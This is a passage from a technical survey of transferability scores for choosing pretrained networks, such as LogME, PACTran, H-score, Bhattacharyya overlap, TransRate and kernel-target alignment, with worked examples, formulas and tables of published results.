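Ordinary least squares gives the useful feature a weight of 0.6 in both models and the irrelevant one a weight of 0, with the same squared error of 0.4. The penalty for the irrelevant feature causes most of the fall in LogME. The rest comes from a higher noise estimate, mainly because model B uses 1.84 effective parameters instead of 0.96, which leaves fewer degrees of freedom. The larger $\alpha$ also shrinks the useful weight from 0.58 to 0.53, which makes the fit slightly worse.

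The lower score is justified here. If we leave out each example in turn and predict its label from a least-squares fit to the other three, the mean squared error is 0.15 for model A and 0.35 for model B. With only three examples to fit, the head gives the irrelevant feature some weight by chance.

### Computing it quickly

Applying the updates directly requires inverting a $D\times D$ matrix in every round for every class. You and colleagues estimate that this takes about $10^{13}$ operations for 1,000 features, 10,000 examples and 1,000 classes, enough to make LogME as slow as fine-tuning. They instead decompose $F^\top F = V\,\mathrm{diag}(\sigma)\,V^\top$ once. $A$ has the same eigenvectors $V$ for every $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so inverting it only requires taking the reciprocals of $\alpha+\beta\sigma_i$. For $K$ classes, this reduces the number of operations from order $KD^3+nKD^2$ to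 order $KD^2+nKD+D^3+nD^2$ and makes the computation about a hundred times faster.

A later version of the algorithm decomposes $F$ itself and projects each label column onto the principal directions once. Both $m^\top m$ and the squared error are then simple sums over the squared projections, so each round of updates needs no matrix multiplication.

### The original experiments

Kaichao You and colleagues tested LogME on ten networks pretrained on ImageNet and nine image datasets. They fine-tuned every network on every dataset with 49 combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and used each network's best result for the reference ranking. The table gives weighted Kendall correlations with fine-tuned accuracy. The last column, calculated from their published accuracies, shows how many percentage points of accuracy are lost by choosing the network with the highest LogME instead of the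 best network.

| Dataset | LEEP | NCE | LogME | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Birdsnap (birds) | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Caltech (objects) | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Cars | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR10 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0 |
| CIFAR100 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0 |
| DTD (textures) | −0.08 | −0.38 | 0.48 | 1.8 |
| Pets | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 1.0 |
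| SUN (scenes) | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0 |

LogME averages 0.67, compared with 0.47 for NCE and just under 0.4 for LEEP. The paper describes it as consistently better than LEEP, although LEEP did better on Pets. The largest difference is on textures, which have little in common with ImageNet's object categories. Both older scores correlate negatively with accuracy there.

LogME's top choice was the best network on six of the nine datasets and fell short of the best by a total of 3.1 points on the other three. Over all nine datasets, choosing by NCE would have lost 9.0 points and choosing by LEEP 10.2, but always choosing Inception v3 would have lost only 2.7. Nobody could have known this beforehand, so the comparison is not fair, but it shows that these ten networks and nine datasets are a weak test of whether a score can match models to tasks.

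Further tests covered cases that LEEP and NCE cannot handle. When the task was to predict the size, orientation and position of a shape in synthetic images, LogME's weighted Kendall correlation with performance was 0.84 across the same ten networks. It also ranked four self-supervised networks on aircraft and three on the synthetic shapes in exactly the right order, though with so few networks this could happen by chance. Kaichao You and colleagues also applied LogME to language models.

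The LogME paper considered and rejected the linear probe as an alternative. On Caltech, the accuracy of a retrained head predicted fine-tuned accuracy much less well than LogME did, even with a tuned regularisation strength, and trying more strengths sometimes made the prediction worse. Training the head once took three times as long as computing LogME. However, this comparison used only one dataset, and LogME's advantage did not persist in later experiments with fewer labels, described below.

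### Squared error, one prior and frozen features

The Gaussian noise model treats classification as regression, so it penalises predictions for being too far on the correct side. Suppose the feature of model A were $(10,1,-1,-10)$ instead of $(2,1,-1,-2)$. The first and last examples would be farther from the class boundary, so they should be no harder to classify. But a regression line can't come close to 1 at feature values of both 1 and 10, so LogME falls from −0.82 to −1.29, almost as low as for model B.

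The score also depends on how the labels are coded, because LogME treats them as numbers. With one-hot columns of 0s and 1s instead of 1 and −1, models A and B score −1.03 and −1.07, so their order stays the same but the difference nearly disappears. This shift in the labels matters because the head has no intercept. For model B, the highest evidence now comes from setting every weight to zero.

The number of classes has an even larger effect. With $K$ equally common classes, a head whose weights are all zero gets a LogME of $\tfrac12\log K-1.419$, which is −0.27 for ten classes and 0.88 for a hundred. The value rises with $K$ because a one-hot column contains a larger share of 0s when there are more classes, so a constant prediction of 0 fits it better. This effect appears in the original results, where ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, had a higher LogME on CIFAR100 than on CIFAR10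 (1.13 versus 0.47) but a lower fine-tuned accuracy (87.6% versus 97.9%). LogME can compare models on one dataset, but its raw values are misleading for comparing tasks with different numbers of classes.

All the weights also share one prior precision $\alpha$. Scaling every feature by the same factor leaves LogME unchanged, because $\alpha$ adjusts, but scaling only some of them changes it. Dividing model B's irrelevant feature by 10 raises the model's score from −1.31 to −0.89, even though the least-squares predictions stay the same. In effect, the shared prior assumes that the directions in which the features vary most are the most likely to matter for the target task. That may be reasonable if the target task resembles the pretraining task, but if the useful information lies in a direction with little variation, LogME will underrate the model.

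The third assumption concerns fine-tuning. You et al. acknowledge that LogME measures features as they are before fine-tuning, and leave the changes to future work. In their own data, LogME failed on NASNet-A Mobile, a small network meant for phones. The network tied for third by LogME on aircraft but came last after fine-tuning, with 72.8% accuracy, ten points below the next worst. On cars it was fourth by LogME and again last in accuracy. Since LogME rated its frozen features highly, the network must have gained less from fine-tuning than the others did.

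### PACTran: a bound for classification

Ding and colleagues designed PACTran to remove the first of these weaknesses. They object that squared error is a good approximation to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, only if the features carry little information about the labels, and a model with such features would be of no use. Their starting point is a PAC-Bayesian bound, a type of theorem that limits the expected loss on new data. Let $P$ be a prior distribution over heads and $Q$ a distribution chosen after seeing the training data. With high probability,

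$$L(Q)\ \le\ \hat L(Q)+\frac1\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)+C,$$

where $L$ is the average loss on new examples, $\hat L$ is the average loss on the training examples, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $Q$ has moved from the prior, $\lambda$ is a positive constant and $C$ doesn't depend on $Q$.

The $Q$ that minimises the right-hand side reduces the bound, apart from $C$, to

$$-\frac1\lambda\log\int P(h)\,e^{-\lambda\hat L(h)}\,dh.$$

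If $\lambda=n$ and the loss is a negative log-likelihood, the integral is exactly the evidence. LogME is thus the case with a Gaussian likelihood, apart from its fitting of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the data. With cross-entropy the integral has no closed form, so Ding and colleagues approximate it. Their most successful version, PACTran-Gaussian, uses a Gaussian prior of variance $\sigma_0^2$ and finds the regularised logistic head $\theta_*$ by numerical optimisation. The score is

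$$\hat L(\theta_*)+\frac{\|\theta_*\|^2}{2\lambda\sigma_0^2}+\frac{KD}{2\lambda}\log\left(1+\frac{\lambda\sigma_0^2}{KD}\,\mathrm{Tr}\,\nabla^2\hat L(\theta_*)\right),$$

and lower values are better because it estimates a loss. The last term depends on the total curvature of the loss at $\theta_*$. It is small if the loss is flat there, meaning that small changes to the weights hardly affect the predictions. It has the same form as LogME's penalty for flexibility, except that it replaces the separate curvature in each direction with the average.

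Ding and colleagues tested LogME on the same 16 networks and nine image tasks as LEEP and N-LEEP. The networks are all ResNet-50s with different pretraining, and the reference ranking uses each network's lowest error across eight full fine-tuning runs and five head-only runs. The table gives average Kendall correlations for 2, 5 and 10 labelled examples per class, with the same linear classifier as before for comparison.

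| Networks | Examples per class | LogME | Linear classifier | PACTran-Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 2 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| All 16 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| All 16 | 10 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| The 10 with 2,048 features | 2 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| The 10 with 2,048 features | 5 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| The 10 with 2,048 features | 10 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.53 |

The upper half of the table overstates PACTran's advantage. Four of the 16 networks have only 128 features and two have 1,536, and the networks with more features tended to do better after fine-tuning. Ranking the networks by number of features alone gives a correlation of 0.48, twice LogME's best result. Among the other ten networks, which all have the same number of features, PACTran's lead over LogME shrinks from 0.4–0.5 to 0.10–0.16. PACTran is still the best of the three methods in every row, so the change of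 loss and penalty seems to help when labels are scarce.

The theory also gives weaker support to comparisons between networks with different numbers of features. Ding and colleagues drop the constant $C$ because they treat it as the same for every model, but $C$ depends on $\lambda$. The fixed settings they use for these image networks imply $\lambda = nD/10$, which varies with the number of features. Leaving out $C$ could therefore put the networks in a different order from the full bound. This problem does not arise among the ten networks with 2,048 features.

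PACTran-Gaussian also requires choosing a prior variance and a regularisation strength, whereas LogME sets its two precisions automatically. For the 108 question-answering models from the LEEP comparison, a search chose values for both a hundred times smaller than the fixed values used for images. With 200 labelled examples, PACTran-Gaussian had a Kendall correlation of 0.58 with performance, ahead of LEEP, the linear classifier (0.53) and LogME (0.40). With 40 examples, its correlation was 0.45, slightly below LEEP's. PACTran still uses frozen features because Ding and colleagues apply the bound only to the head, to keep the calculation fast.

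## H-score, Bhattacharyya overlap and TransRate: scores of class separation

If a model's frozen features already place the target classes in separate groups, a new head should easily learn to tell them apart. H-score, the Gaussian Bhattacharyya coefficient and TransRate measure this separation from the features, without training a head or using source classes. H-score compares the distances between class means with the overall spread of the features. The other two also account for the shape of each class, so they must estimate more quantities from the same data.

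### H-score and the best linear fit

H-score dates from 2019 and is the oldest of the three. Bao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Transferability in Task Transfer Learning*, define it as

$$H = \mathrm{tr}\left(\Sigma_f^{-1}\,\Sigma_z\right).$$

Here $\Sigma_f$ is the covariance matrix of the features over all examples. $\Sigma_z$ is the covariance matrix after replacing each example's features with its class mean, so it measures only how far apart the class means are. The trace (tr) is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

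In the LogME example, the labels are $(1,1,-1,-1)$ and model A's only feature is $(2,1,-1,-2)$, which has a variance of 2.5. Its class means are 1.5 and −1.5, which have a variance of 2.25, so $H = 2.25/2.5 = 0.9$. Model B adds the feature $(3,-3,-3,3)$, which has a variance of 9 but a mean of 0 in both classes, so it contributes $0/9$ and the H-score is still 0.9. Multiplying by $\Sigma_f^{-1}$ in effect whitens the features, making them uncorrelated with variance 1, so the size of the irrelevant feature doesn't affect the H-score. LogME, by contrast, falls from −0.82 for model A to −1.31 for model B.

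H-score also measures how well a linear head can fit the labels. Give each of the $K$ classes a column that holds $1/\sqrt{n_k}$ for its $n_k$ members and 0 for all other examples. If $E$ is the smallest total squared error with which a linear head can predict these columns, then

$$H = (K-1) - E.$$

For two classes, this is the fraction of the labels' variance that a least-squares fit explains. The best fit for model A leaves a squared error of 0.4 out of a total of 4, so the fraction explained is again 0.9.

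Bao and colleagues derive squared error from cross-entropy by assuming that inputs and labels are almost independent. Ding and colleagues consider H-score better founded than LEEP because it is optimal for its own loss, but they object that people rarely train classifiers with that loss. Moving model A's outer points to 10 and −10 lowers H-score from 0.9 to 0.6, and it lowers LogME too.

Bao and colleagues first trained CIFAR100 classifiers on features from each of five layers of an ImageNet ResNet-50. The classifiers' cross-entropy fell almost linearly as H-score rose. They then compared eight networks from Taskonomy, a collection of indoor photographs with labels for many vision tasks. Each network was trained on a different task, such as estimating depth or finding edges. H-score ranked the network trained on the target task first for six of the eight tasks and third for the other two.

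Later work uses H-score for more than ranking. *H-ensemble* (2023) combines features from several models, choosing the weights that maximize the combination's H-score. *Exploiting Task Relationships in Continual Learning via Transferability-Aware Task Embeddings* (2025) uses it to describe how tasks relate when a model learns them one after another.

### Too many features for the data

Suppose model C has both of model B's features and a third, $(1,-2,2,-1)$. This feature has a variance of 2.5 and class means of −0.5 and 0.5, so it adds $0.25/2.5 = 0.1$ and brings the H-score to 1, the maximum for two classes. But the H-score is also 1 for the labels $(1,-1,1,-1)$, $(1,-1,-1,1)$ and every other way of dividing the four points into two classes. This happens because $n$ examples with at least $n-1$ independent features can fit any labels perfectly, which is the problem LogME guards against.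 $E$ is then 0 and the H-score is $K-1$.

H-score is inflated even when there are fewer features than this. With $D$ independent features and randomly shuffled labels, its average is

$$\frac{D(K-1)}{n-1}.$$

Plain H-score favours networks with more features. On 10,000 images in ten classes, 2,048 features unrelated to the labels would score about 1.8 out of a possible 9, while 512 such features would score about 0.5.

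This problem affects the Taskonomy results. Six of the eight tasks produce images, so Bao and colleagues reduced the output to 16 colours, calculated an H-score for predicting each pixel's colour, and averaged over pixels. With 2,048 features and 20,000 images, features unrelated to the colours would have an average H-score of 1.54 if all 16 colours occurred at every pixel. The published scores for these tasks range from 1.38 to 2.24, and 17 of the 48 are below 1.54. All eight networks have the same number of features, so the inflation gives none of them an advantage, but some of the differences in score may be noise.

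It also explains H-score's uneven record in the LEEP experiments. The small five-class tasks had 250 images each, fewer than the 512 features of the 18-layer ImageNet network, so the exact H-score was 4 for every such task and could not predict which would be easier. With the CIFAR10 network, which had only 64 features, H-score often beat LEEP.

Ibrahim and colleagues showed on synthetic data with 1,000 features and ten classes that small samples can inflate the H-score to about 75 times its value for a million examples. Their plotted scores approach 80, although an exact H-score for ten classes cannot exceed 9. Rounding error is the likely cause. Some eigenvalues of the covariance matrix should be zero, but rounding can make them tiny nonzero numbers, and inverting those gives very large values.

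Their remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the covariance matrix with a simpler one that has the same average variance $\sigma$ in every direction:

$$\Sigma_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\Sigma_f + \alpha\sigma I, \qquad H_\alpha = \mathrm{tr}\left(\Sigma_\alpha^{-1}\,(1-\alpha)\,\Sigma_z\right)$$

A standard formula by Ledoit and Wolf sets $\alpha$ from the data, giving a larger value when there are too few examples to estimate the covariance well. For model B, $\alpha$ is 0.56 and the H-score falls from 0.9 to 0.23. For model C, $\alpha$ is 0.91 and the score falls from 1 to 0.05. Model A keeps its 0.9 because a single feature needs no shrinkage. The models are now in a sensible order, but the score depends on the relative sizes of the features, as LogME's does. If the labels followed model C's largest feature instead of its first, the shrunken score would be 0.16.

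Ibrahim and colleagues found that shrinkage greatly improved H-score for comparing tasks but did little by itself for choosing among models. They ranked nine ImageNet networks of different designs, using 50 images per class. The table gives Pearson correlations with accuracy. For the last row, they retrained some of the later layers as well as the head.

| Test | H-score | With shrinkage | With shrinkage and projection | LogME | LEEP |
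|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100, head only | −0.19 | 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| CIFAR10, head only | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR100, later layers too | −0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | – | 0.98 |

The large gain came from a random projection, which replaces each network's features with 128 random combinations of them, so that every network has the same number of features. The table does not include plain H-score after projection. With 128 features and 5,000 CIFAR100 images, the covariance matrix would be fairly easy to estimate, so projection without shrinkage might have been enough there.

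### Overlap between Gaussian classes

H-score ignores differences in class shape. Two classes with the same mean get an H-score of 0, even if one forms a tight cluster and the other a wide ring around it. The Gaussian Bhattacharyya coefficient accounts for such differences. Pándy, Agostinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Transferability Estimation using Bhattacharyya Class Separability*, fit a Gaussian to the features of each class and measure how much each pair of classes overlaps.

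For two densities $p$ and $q$, the Bhattacharyya coefficient is

$$\mathrm{BC} = \int \sqrt{p(x)\,q(x)}\,dx.$$

It is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they do not overlap at all. For Gaussians with means $\mu_1,\mu_2$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_1,\Sigma_2$, it equals $e^{-D_B}$, where

$$D_B = \frac18(\mu_1-\mu_2)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_2)+\frac12\log\frac{|\Sigma|}{\sqrt{|\Sigma_1||\Sigma_2|}}, \qquad \Sigma=\frac{\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2}{2}.$$

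The first term grows with the distance between the means, and the second with the difference in shape. The score is minus the sum of the coefficients over all pairs of classes, so higher is better.

The overlap limits how often the best possible classifier on these features makes mistakes. If two classes are equally common, that classifier's error rate is $\frac12\int\min(p,q)\,dx$. The smaller of two densities is never greater than the square root of their product, so the error rate is at most $\mathrm{BC}/2$. In model A, both classes are Gaussian with a variance of 0.5 and their means are 3 apart, which gives $D_B = 2.25$ and an overlap of 0.105. The error rate is then at most 5.3%, and its actual value is 1.7%. Pándy and colleagues point out that this guarantee requires Gaussian classes and frozen features, so it does not extend to full fine-tuning.

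Estimating a full covariance matrix for each class takes far more data than most classes provide. Pándy and colleagues use a bird dataset with about 30 images per class, while a typical network has hundreds or thousands of features. They therefore reduce the features to 64 principal components and assume that each class is spherical, with the same variance in every direction. They chose both settings by comparing rankings with fine-tuned accuracy on CIFAR10.

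The spherical assumption makes the score sensitive to irrelevant features. In model B, the useful feature has a variance of 0.5 within each class and the irrelevant one has 18. The overlap is 0.105 if each feature has its own variance but 0.885 if both share the average, 9.25. Principal component analysis cannot solve this problem, because it keeps the directions that vary most, whether or not they help separate the classes.

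Small differences in spread can also greatly reduce the overlap in 64 dimensions. If two spherical classes have the same mean but one has twice the variance, their overlap is 0.97 in one dimension and only 0.15 in 64. The classes then score as well separated, although a linear head could make little use of the difference and fine-tuning might make more.

### TransRate

TransRate is an estimate of the mutual information between features and labels, which is the amount that the features reveal about the class. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Frustratingly Easy Transferability Estimation*, calculate it as the uncertainty of the features minus their remaining uncertainty once the class is known. Both quantities are hard to estimate in high dimensions, so they substitute the coding rate, roughly the amount of information needed to store a feature vector with a squared error of at most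 $\epsilon$ per feature:

$$R(Z,\epsilon) = \frac12\log\det\left(I+\frac{1}{n\epsilon}ZZ^\top\right) = \frac12\sum_i\log\left(1+\frac{s_i}{\epsilon}\right)$$

The matrix $Z$ has one column of features per example, after subtracting the overall mean, and $s_i$ is the variance along the $i$th principal direction. A direction with variance much smaller than $\epsilon$ adds almost nothing to the coding rate, while one with variance $100\epsilon$ adds $\frac12\log 101 \approx 2.3$. The determinant multiplies the contributions of all directions, so the coding rate is in effect the logarithm of the volume the features occupy.

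TransRate subtracts the average coding rate of the separate classes, where $Z_c$ holds the $n_c$ examples of class $c$:

$$\mathrm{TrR} = R(Z,\epsilon)-\sum_c\frac{n_c}{n}R(Z_c,\epsilon)$$

It is high if the whole dataset fills a large volume and each class only a small one. (The code printed in the paper weights all classes equally, which gives a different result if their sizes differ.)

This formula is flawed because $Z_c$ still has the overall mean subtracted, when each class should be measured around its own mean. In model A, the average squared feature value is 2.5 both in the whole dataset and in each class, so the coding rates are equal and TransRate is 0, its lowest possible value. The same happens with any two classes of equal size and equal covariance, however far apart they are. Model A's feature separates the classes perfectly, yet Huang and colleagues state that no classifier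 can beat random guessing when TransRate is at its minimum. Subtracting the class means would give $\frac12\log(2.5/0.25)=1.15$ for small $\epsilon$. The flaw is less serious with many classes, because their means usually lie in different directions from the centre.

High dimension causes a second problem. In model C, each class has two examples, which vary in only two of the three directions and so occupy almost no volume. TransRate rises to 2.93, but it is also 2.93 for the labels $(1,-1,1,-1)$ and 2.71 for $(1,-1,-1,1)$, so it hardly depends on the labels. These values use the paper's default, $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$, and its scaling of the features to a fixed total size. Reducing $\epsilon$ to $10^{-8}$ would add 4.6 to all three. Huang and colleagues argue that the effect of $\epsilon$ nearly cancels in the subtraction, but this requires each class to vary in as many directions as the whole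 dataset. In their tests, the rankings barely changed once $\epsilon$ was below $10^{-3}$.

| Score on the four points | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-score | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| H-score with shrinkage | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Overlap, one variance per feature (lower is better) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Overlap, spherical classes (lower is better) | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| TransRate | 0 | 0.05 | 2.93 |

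To compare different networks, Huang and colleagues add a step to the formula above. They multiply both $ZZ^\top$ and $Z_cZ_c^\top$ by $(ZZ^\top)^{-1}UU^\top$, where $U$ contains the class means. For classes of equal size, the trace of this multiplier is proportional to H-score, so TransRate's results for choosing networks may come partly from the same information. The extra step doesn't help model A, because it changes the total and class matrices in the same way.

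### SFDA and NCTI

Two later scores try to anticipate how fine-tuning will change the features. SFDA, or self-challenging Fisher discriminant analysis, comes from Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Not All Models Are Equal*. Its first step is a Fisher projection, which finds the combinations of features that spread the class means apart most, relative to the spread within classes. In the projected space, a simple classifier gives each example $x$ a probability $p$ of belonging to its true class. SFDA then makes the task harder by moving every example towards the mean $m$ of all the other classes:

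$$\bar x = p\,x+(1-p)\,m$$

An example with $p=0.9$ moves a tenth of the way, while one with $p=0.3$ moves most of the way. SFDA then repeats the projection and classification on the moved examples, and the score is the total log-probability of the true labels. SFDA includes this step because networks tend to learn easy examples early in training and differ mainly on the hard ones.

Shao and colleagues tested SFDA on 11 ImageNet networks and 11 datasets. Its average weighted Kendall correlation with fine-tuned accuracy was 0.71, compared with 0.65 when examples were not moved. On a dataset of flowers, however, moving the examples lowered the correlation from 0.67 to 0.54. SFDA also adjusts the projection's regularisation strength to the spread within classes. This mattered more on average, as fixing the strength at 0.5 reduced the correlation to 0.56. The adjustment depends on the absolute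 size of the features, so multiplying all of them by a constant can change the score.

*How Far Pre-trained Models Are from Neural Collapse on the Target Dataset* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) introduces NCTI, which measures how far a model's frozen features on the target data are from neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in the training of classifiers. In neural collapse, the features of each class contract towards their mean, the class means spread out evenly, and choosing the nearest class mean becomes enough to classify an example. The method assumes that a model that starts closer to this state will do better after fine-tuning. Wang et al. report the best accuracy at the time over 11 datasets, at about ten times the speed of existing methods.

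There is some evidence for this assumption. *Unleashing the power of Neural Collapse for Transferability Estimation* (2023) tracked several ImageNet networks during fine-tuning on two datasets and found that their ranking by degree of collapse stayed mostly the same. *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse* (2022) found that networks with more collapsed features on the target data transferred better. Collapse on the pretraining data seems to have the opposite effect. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022), networks whose features had collapsed more on their own training images did worse on new tasks. The last two findings are compatible because features that collapse on the old classes may lose distinctions that the new classes need.

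Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025), in *Occam's model*, doubt that collapse is a reliable guide, because it is a by-product of the loss function that appears only after the class boundaries have mostly settled. Measuring collapse may also add little to a linear probe. Xu and Liu (2023), in *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks*, propose a measure of collapse directly related to a linear probe's loss.

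### The original results

These are the average weighted Kendall correlations with accuracy after full fine-tuning, calculated from the published results for each dataset.

| Test | LEEP | LogME | H-score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pándy and colleagues: 9 networks, 8 datasets | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.22 | Bhattacharyya: 0.47 |
| Huang and colleagues: one design with up to 11 pretraining datasets, 12 target datasets | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.63 | TransRate: 0.74 |
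| Huang and colleagues: 13 networks, 8 datasets | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.68 | TransRate: 0.81 |
| Shao and colleagues: 11 networks, 11 datasets | 0.41 | 0.51 | – | SFDA: 0.71 |

Each new score came first in the paper that introduced it, but the older scores' results vary so much that the rows are hard to compare. Fine-tuning settings may explain part of the variation. Pándy and colleagues trained every network at the same learning rate, while the other two groups searched for good settings.

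The Bhattacharyya score's lead over LEEP also depends on the measure of agreement. The lead nearly disappears with plain Kendall correlation, which is 0.37 for the Bhattacharyya score and 0.35 for LEEP. The score was still useful for making a shortlist. Its top three networks included the best one on seven of the eight datasets, compared with six for LEEP, three for H-score and one for LogME. Three networks drawn at random from the nine would include the best on two or three datasets.

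Pándy and colleagues also tested their score on semantic segmentation, the task of assigning a class to every pixel. They trained one network on each of 17 datasets, then predicted which of the other 16 networks would do best on each dataset after fine-tuning. The Bhattacharyya score identified the best network for 11 of the 17 datasets, LogME for 10 and LEEP for 8. Because there were so many pixels, they could drop the spherical assumption and give each direction its own variance, which improved the results. LogME was slightly better at ordering all the candidates, with an average weighted Kendall correlation of 0.63 against 0.59 for the Bhattacharyya score.

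TransRate can also help decide how many layers of a pretrained network to keep. Huang and colleagues kept the first layers of a network, replaced the later ones with untrained layers, and trained the whole network. TransRate ranked the options in exactly the right order in nine of 15 experiments, while its best rival did so in three. Twelve of the experiments had only four options.

TransRate did much worse when Ibrahim and colleagues tested it on nine ImageNet networks. Its Pearson correlation with the accuracy of a retrained head was −0.20 on CIFAR100 and 0.31 on CIFAR10, and neither correlation was statistically significant.

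## Kernel-target alignment and how many examples a task needs

Kernel-target alignment gives more weight to the directions in which the features vary most, whereas H-score weights every direction of variation equally, however small the variation. The extra weight is useful when labels are scarce, because a regularised head learns from those directions first. The same reasoning leads to a formula for how the error falls as the number of labelled examples grows.

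### Alignment as a cosine

The kernel matrix of a model is the table of inner products between the features of every pair of examples, $K_{ij}=\phi(x_i)\cdot\phi(x_j)$, or $K=FF^\top$. Ridge regression on the features needs only this table to make its predictions for these examples. With labels of 1 and −1, the ideal table would be $yy^\top$, which has a 1 for every pair from the same class and a −1 for every other pair. Cristianini, Elisseeff and colleagues, in *On Kernel-Target Alignment*, introduced a score in 2001 that treats both tables as long vectors and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

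$$A=\frac{\langle K,\,yy^\top\rangle_F}{\|K\|_F\,\|yy^\top\|_F}=\frac{y^\top K y}{n\,\|K\|_F}$$

Here $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle_F$ multiplies matching entries and adds up the products, and $\|K\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

In the four-point example, model A's feature $(2,1,-1,-2)$ gives $y^\top K y=36$ and $\|K\|_F=10$, so $A=36/40=0.9$. Model B adds the feature $(3,-3,-3,3)$, which is uncorrelated with the labels. The numerator stays at 36, but $\|K\|_F$ rises to 37.4, so the alignment falls to 0.24, while H-score is 0.9 for both models.

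Cristianini and colleagues proved that the alignment in a random sample is usually close to its expected value, with a typical deviation that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. They also gave an upper bound of about $1-A$ on the error rate of a simple classifier that assigns an input to the class it resembles more on average. This bound is rarely useful, since ordinary linear kernels had alignments of only 0.07 to 0.24 on their two test datasets, which puts the bound at 76% or higher, worse than guessing. Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, found its proof faulty and proved a similar result for a corrected version of the score.

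### Why the features need centring

The original definition gives misleading values when the classes have unequal sizes. If 90% of the labels are 1, a kernel matrix whose entries are all 1 has an alignment of 0.64 with the labels, even though it contains no information about the inputs. With classes of equal size, its alignment would be 0.

The corrected version by Cortes and colleagues subtracts the average feature vector from every example before computing the kernel matrix:

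$$K_c=\left(I-\tfrac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top\right)K\left(I-\tfrac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top\right)$$

In this formula $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. The label table is centred in the same way, and the score is again the cosine. Cortes and colleagues show the effect with an example that places each class at a single point, so the classes are perfectly separate, and uses the kernel $x\cdot x'+1$. The original alignment is 0.71 if the classes are equally large and 0.91 if one of them has 90% of the examples. The centred alignment is 1 in both cases.

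Centring also matters for balanced classes if the features have a large average, as they often do in image networks such as ResNets, whose final features are never negative. Adding 5 to model A's feature gives $(7,6,4,3)$. Any head with an intercept can still separate the classes as well as before, but the uncentred alignment drops from 0.9 to 0.08, while the centred alignment stays at 0.9.

Cortes and colleagues compared several kernels on each of five standard datasets and correlated the kernels' alignment with their accuracy. Centred alignment had a correlation of at least 0.94 on all five. The original, uncentred version was nearly as good on three datasets and had a correlation of 0.86 on a fourth, but on the fifth, splice, its correlation was −0.45, compared with 0.95 after centring.

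### From one number to a spectrum

The kernel matrix can be split into its eigenvectors $u_i$ and eigenvalues $d_i$, as $K=\sum_i d_i u_iu_i^\top$. Each eigenvector is a pattern of values across the $n$ examples, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly the features vary in that pattern. Let $c_i=(u_i\cdot y)^2/n$ be the share of the labels that lies along $u_i$. These shares add up to 1 over all $n$ eigenvectors. Model C, which adds the feature $(1,-2,2,-1)$ to model B, has three eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues:

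| Eigenvector | Eigenvalue | Share of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant feature | 36 | 0 |
| Useful feature | 10 | 0.9 |
| Third feature | 10 | 0.1 |

For two equally large classes and centred features, both scores are sums over these shares:

$$H=\sum_{i:\,d_i>0}c_i,\qquad A=\frac{\sum_i d_i c_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}}$$

H-score adds up the shares, which gives 1 for model C. Alignment multiplies each share by its eigenvalue first, which gives 0.26.

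Ridge regression shows when each weighting is appropriate. With a ridge penalty $z$, its predictions for the training examples are

$$\hat y=\sum_i\frac{d_i}{d_i+z}\,(u_i\cdot y)\,u_i.$$

The regression reproduces nearly all of the labels' component along an eigenvector if $d_i$ is much larger than $z$, and almost none if $d_i$ is much smaller. The agreement between predictions and labels, $y\cdot\hat y/n$, is $\sum_i c_i\,d_i/(d_i+z)$. As $z$ goes to 0, this agreement becomes H-score. If $z$ is much larger than every eigenvalue, it is approximately $\sum_i d_ic_i/z$, which is proportional to the numerator of the alignment. Eigenvalues grow roughly in proportion to the number of examples, so for a fixed $z$, alignment suits small datasets and H-score suits large ones.

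With four examples, model B's leave-one-out error was more than twice model A's, consistent with its lower alignment. Suppose the features are normally distributed, the useful feature explains 90% of the labels' variance, and the rest is noise. With 100 examples, least squares would then have an expected error of 0.102 for model B and 0.101 for model A. The irrelevant feature now adds almost no error, but model B's alignment is still 0.24 and model A's is still 0.9.

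A head with enough features can fit any labels, so training error does not show whether the labels lie in favourable directions. In *On Kernel Eigen-Alignments of KRR*, Liu, Fokoue and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of direction with artificial labels that each followed a single eigenvector. Error on new data was higher for eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues. Stronger regularisation helped only slightly, and only for labels that followed the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. The researchers used artificial labels because the labels in standard datasets tend to be well behaved, which can make training error look more informative than it is.

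An individual share $c_i$ can be unreliable when its eigenvalue is close to another, because a small change in the sample can then mix their eigenvectors. The error bound by Liu and colleagues therefore grows as the gaps between eigenvalues shrink.

### The learning curve

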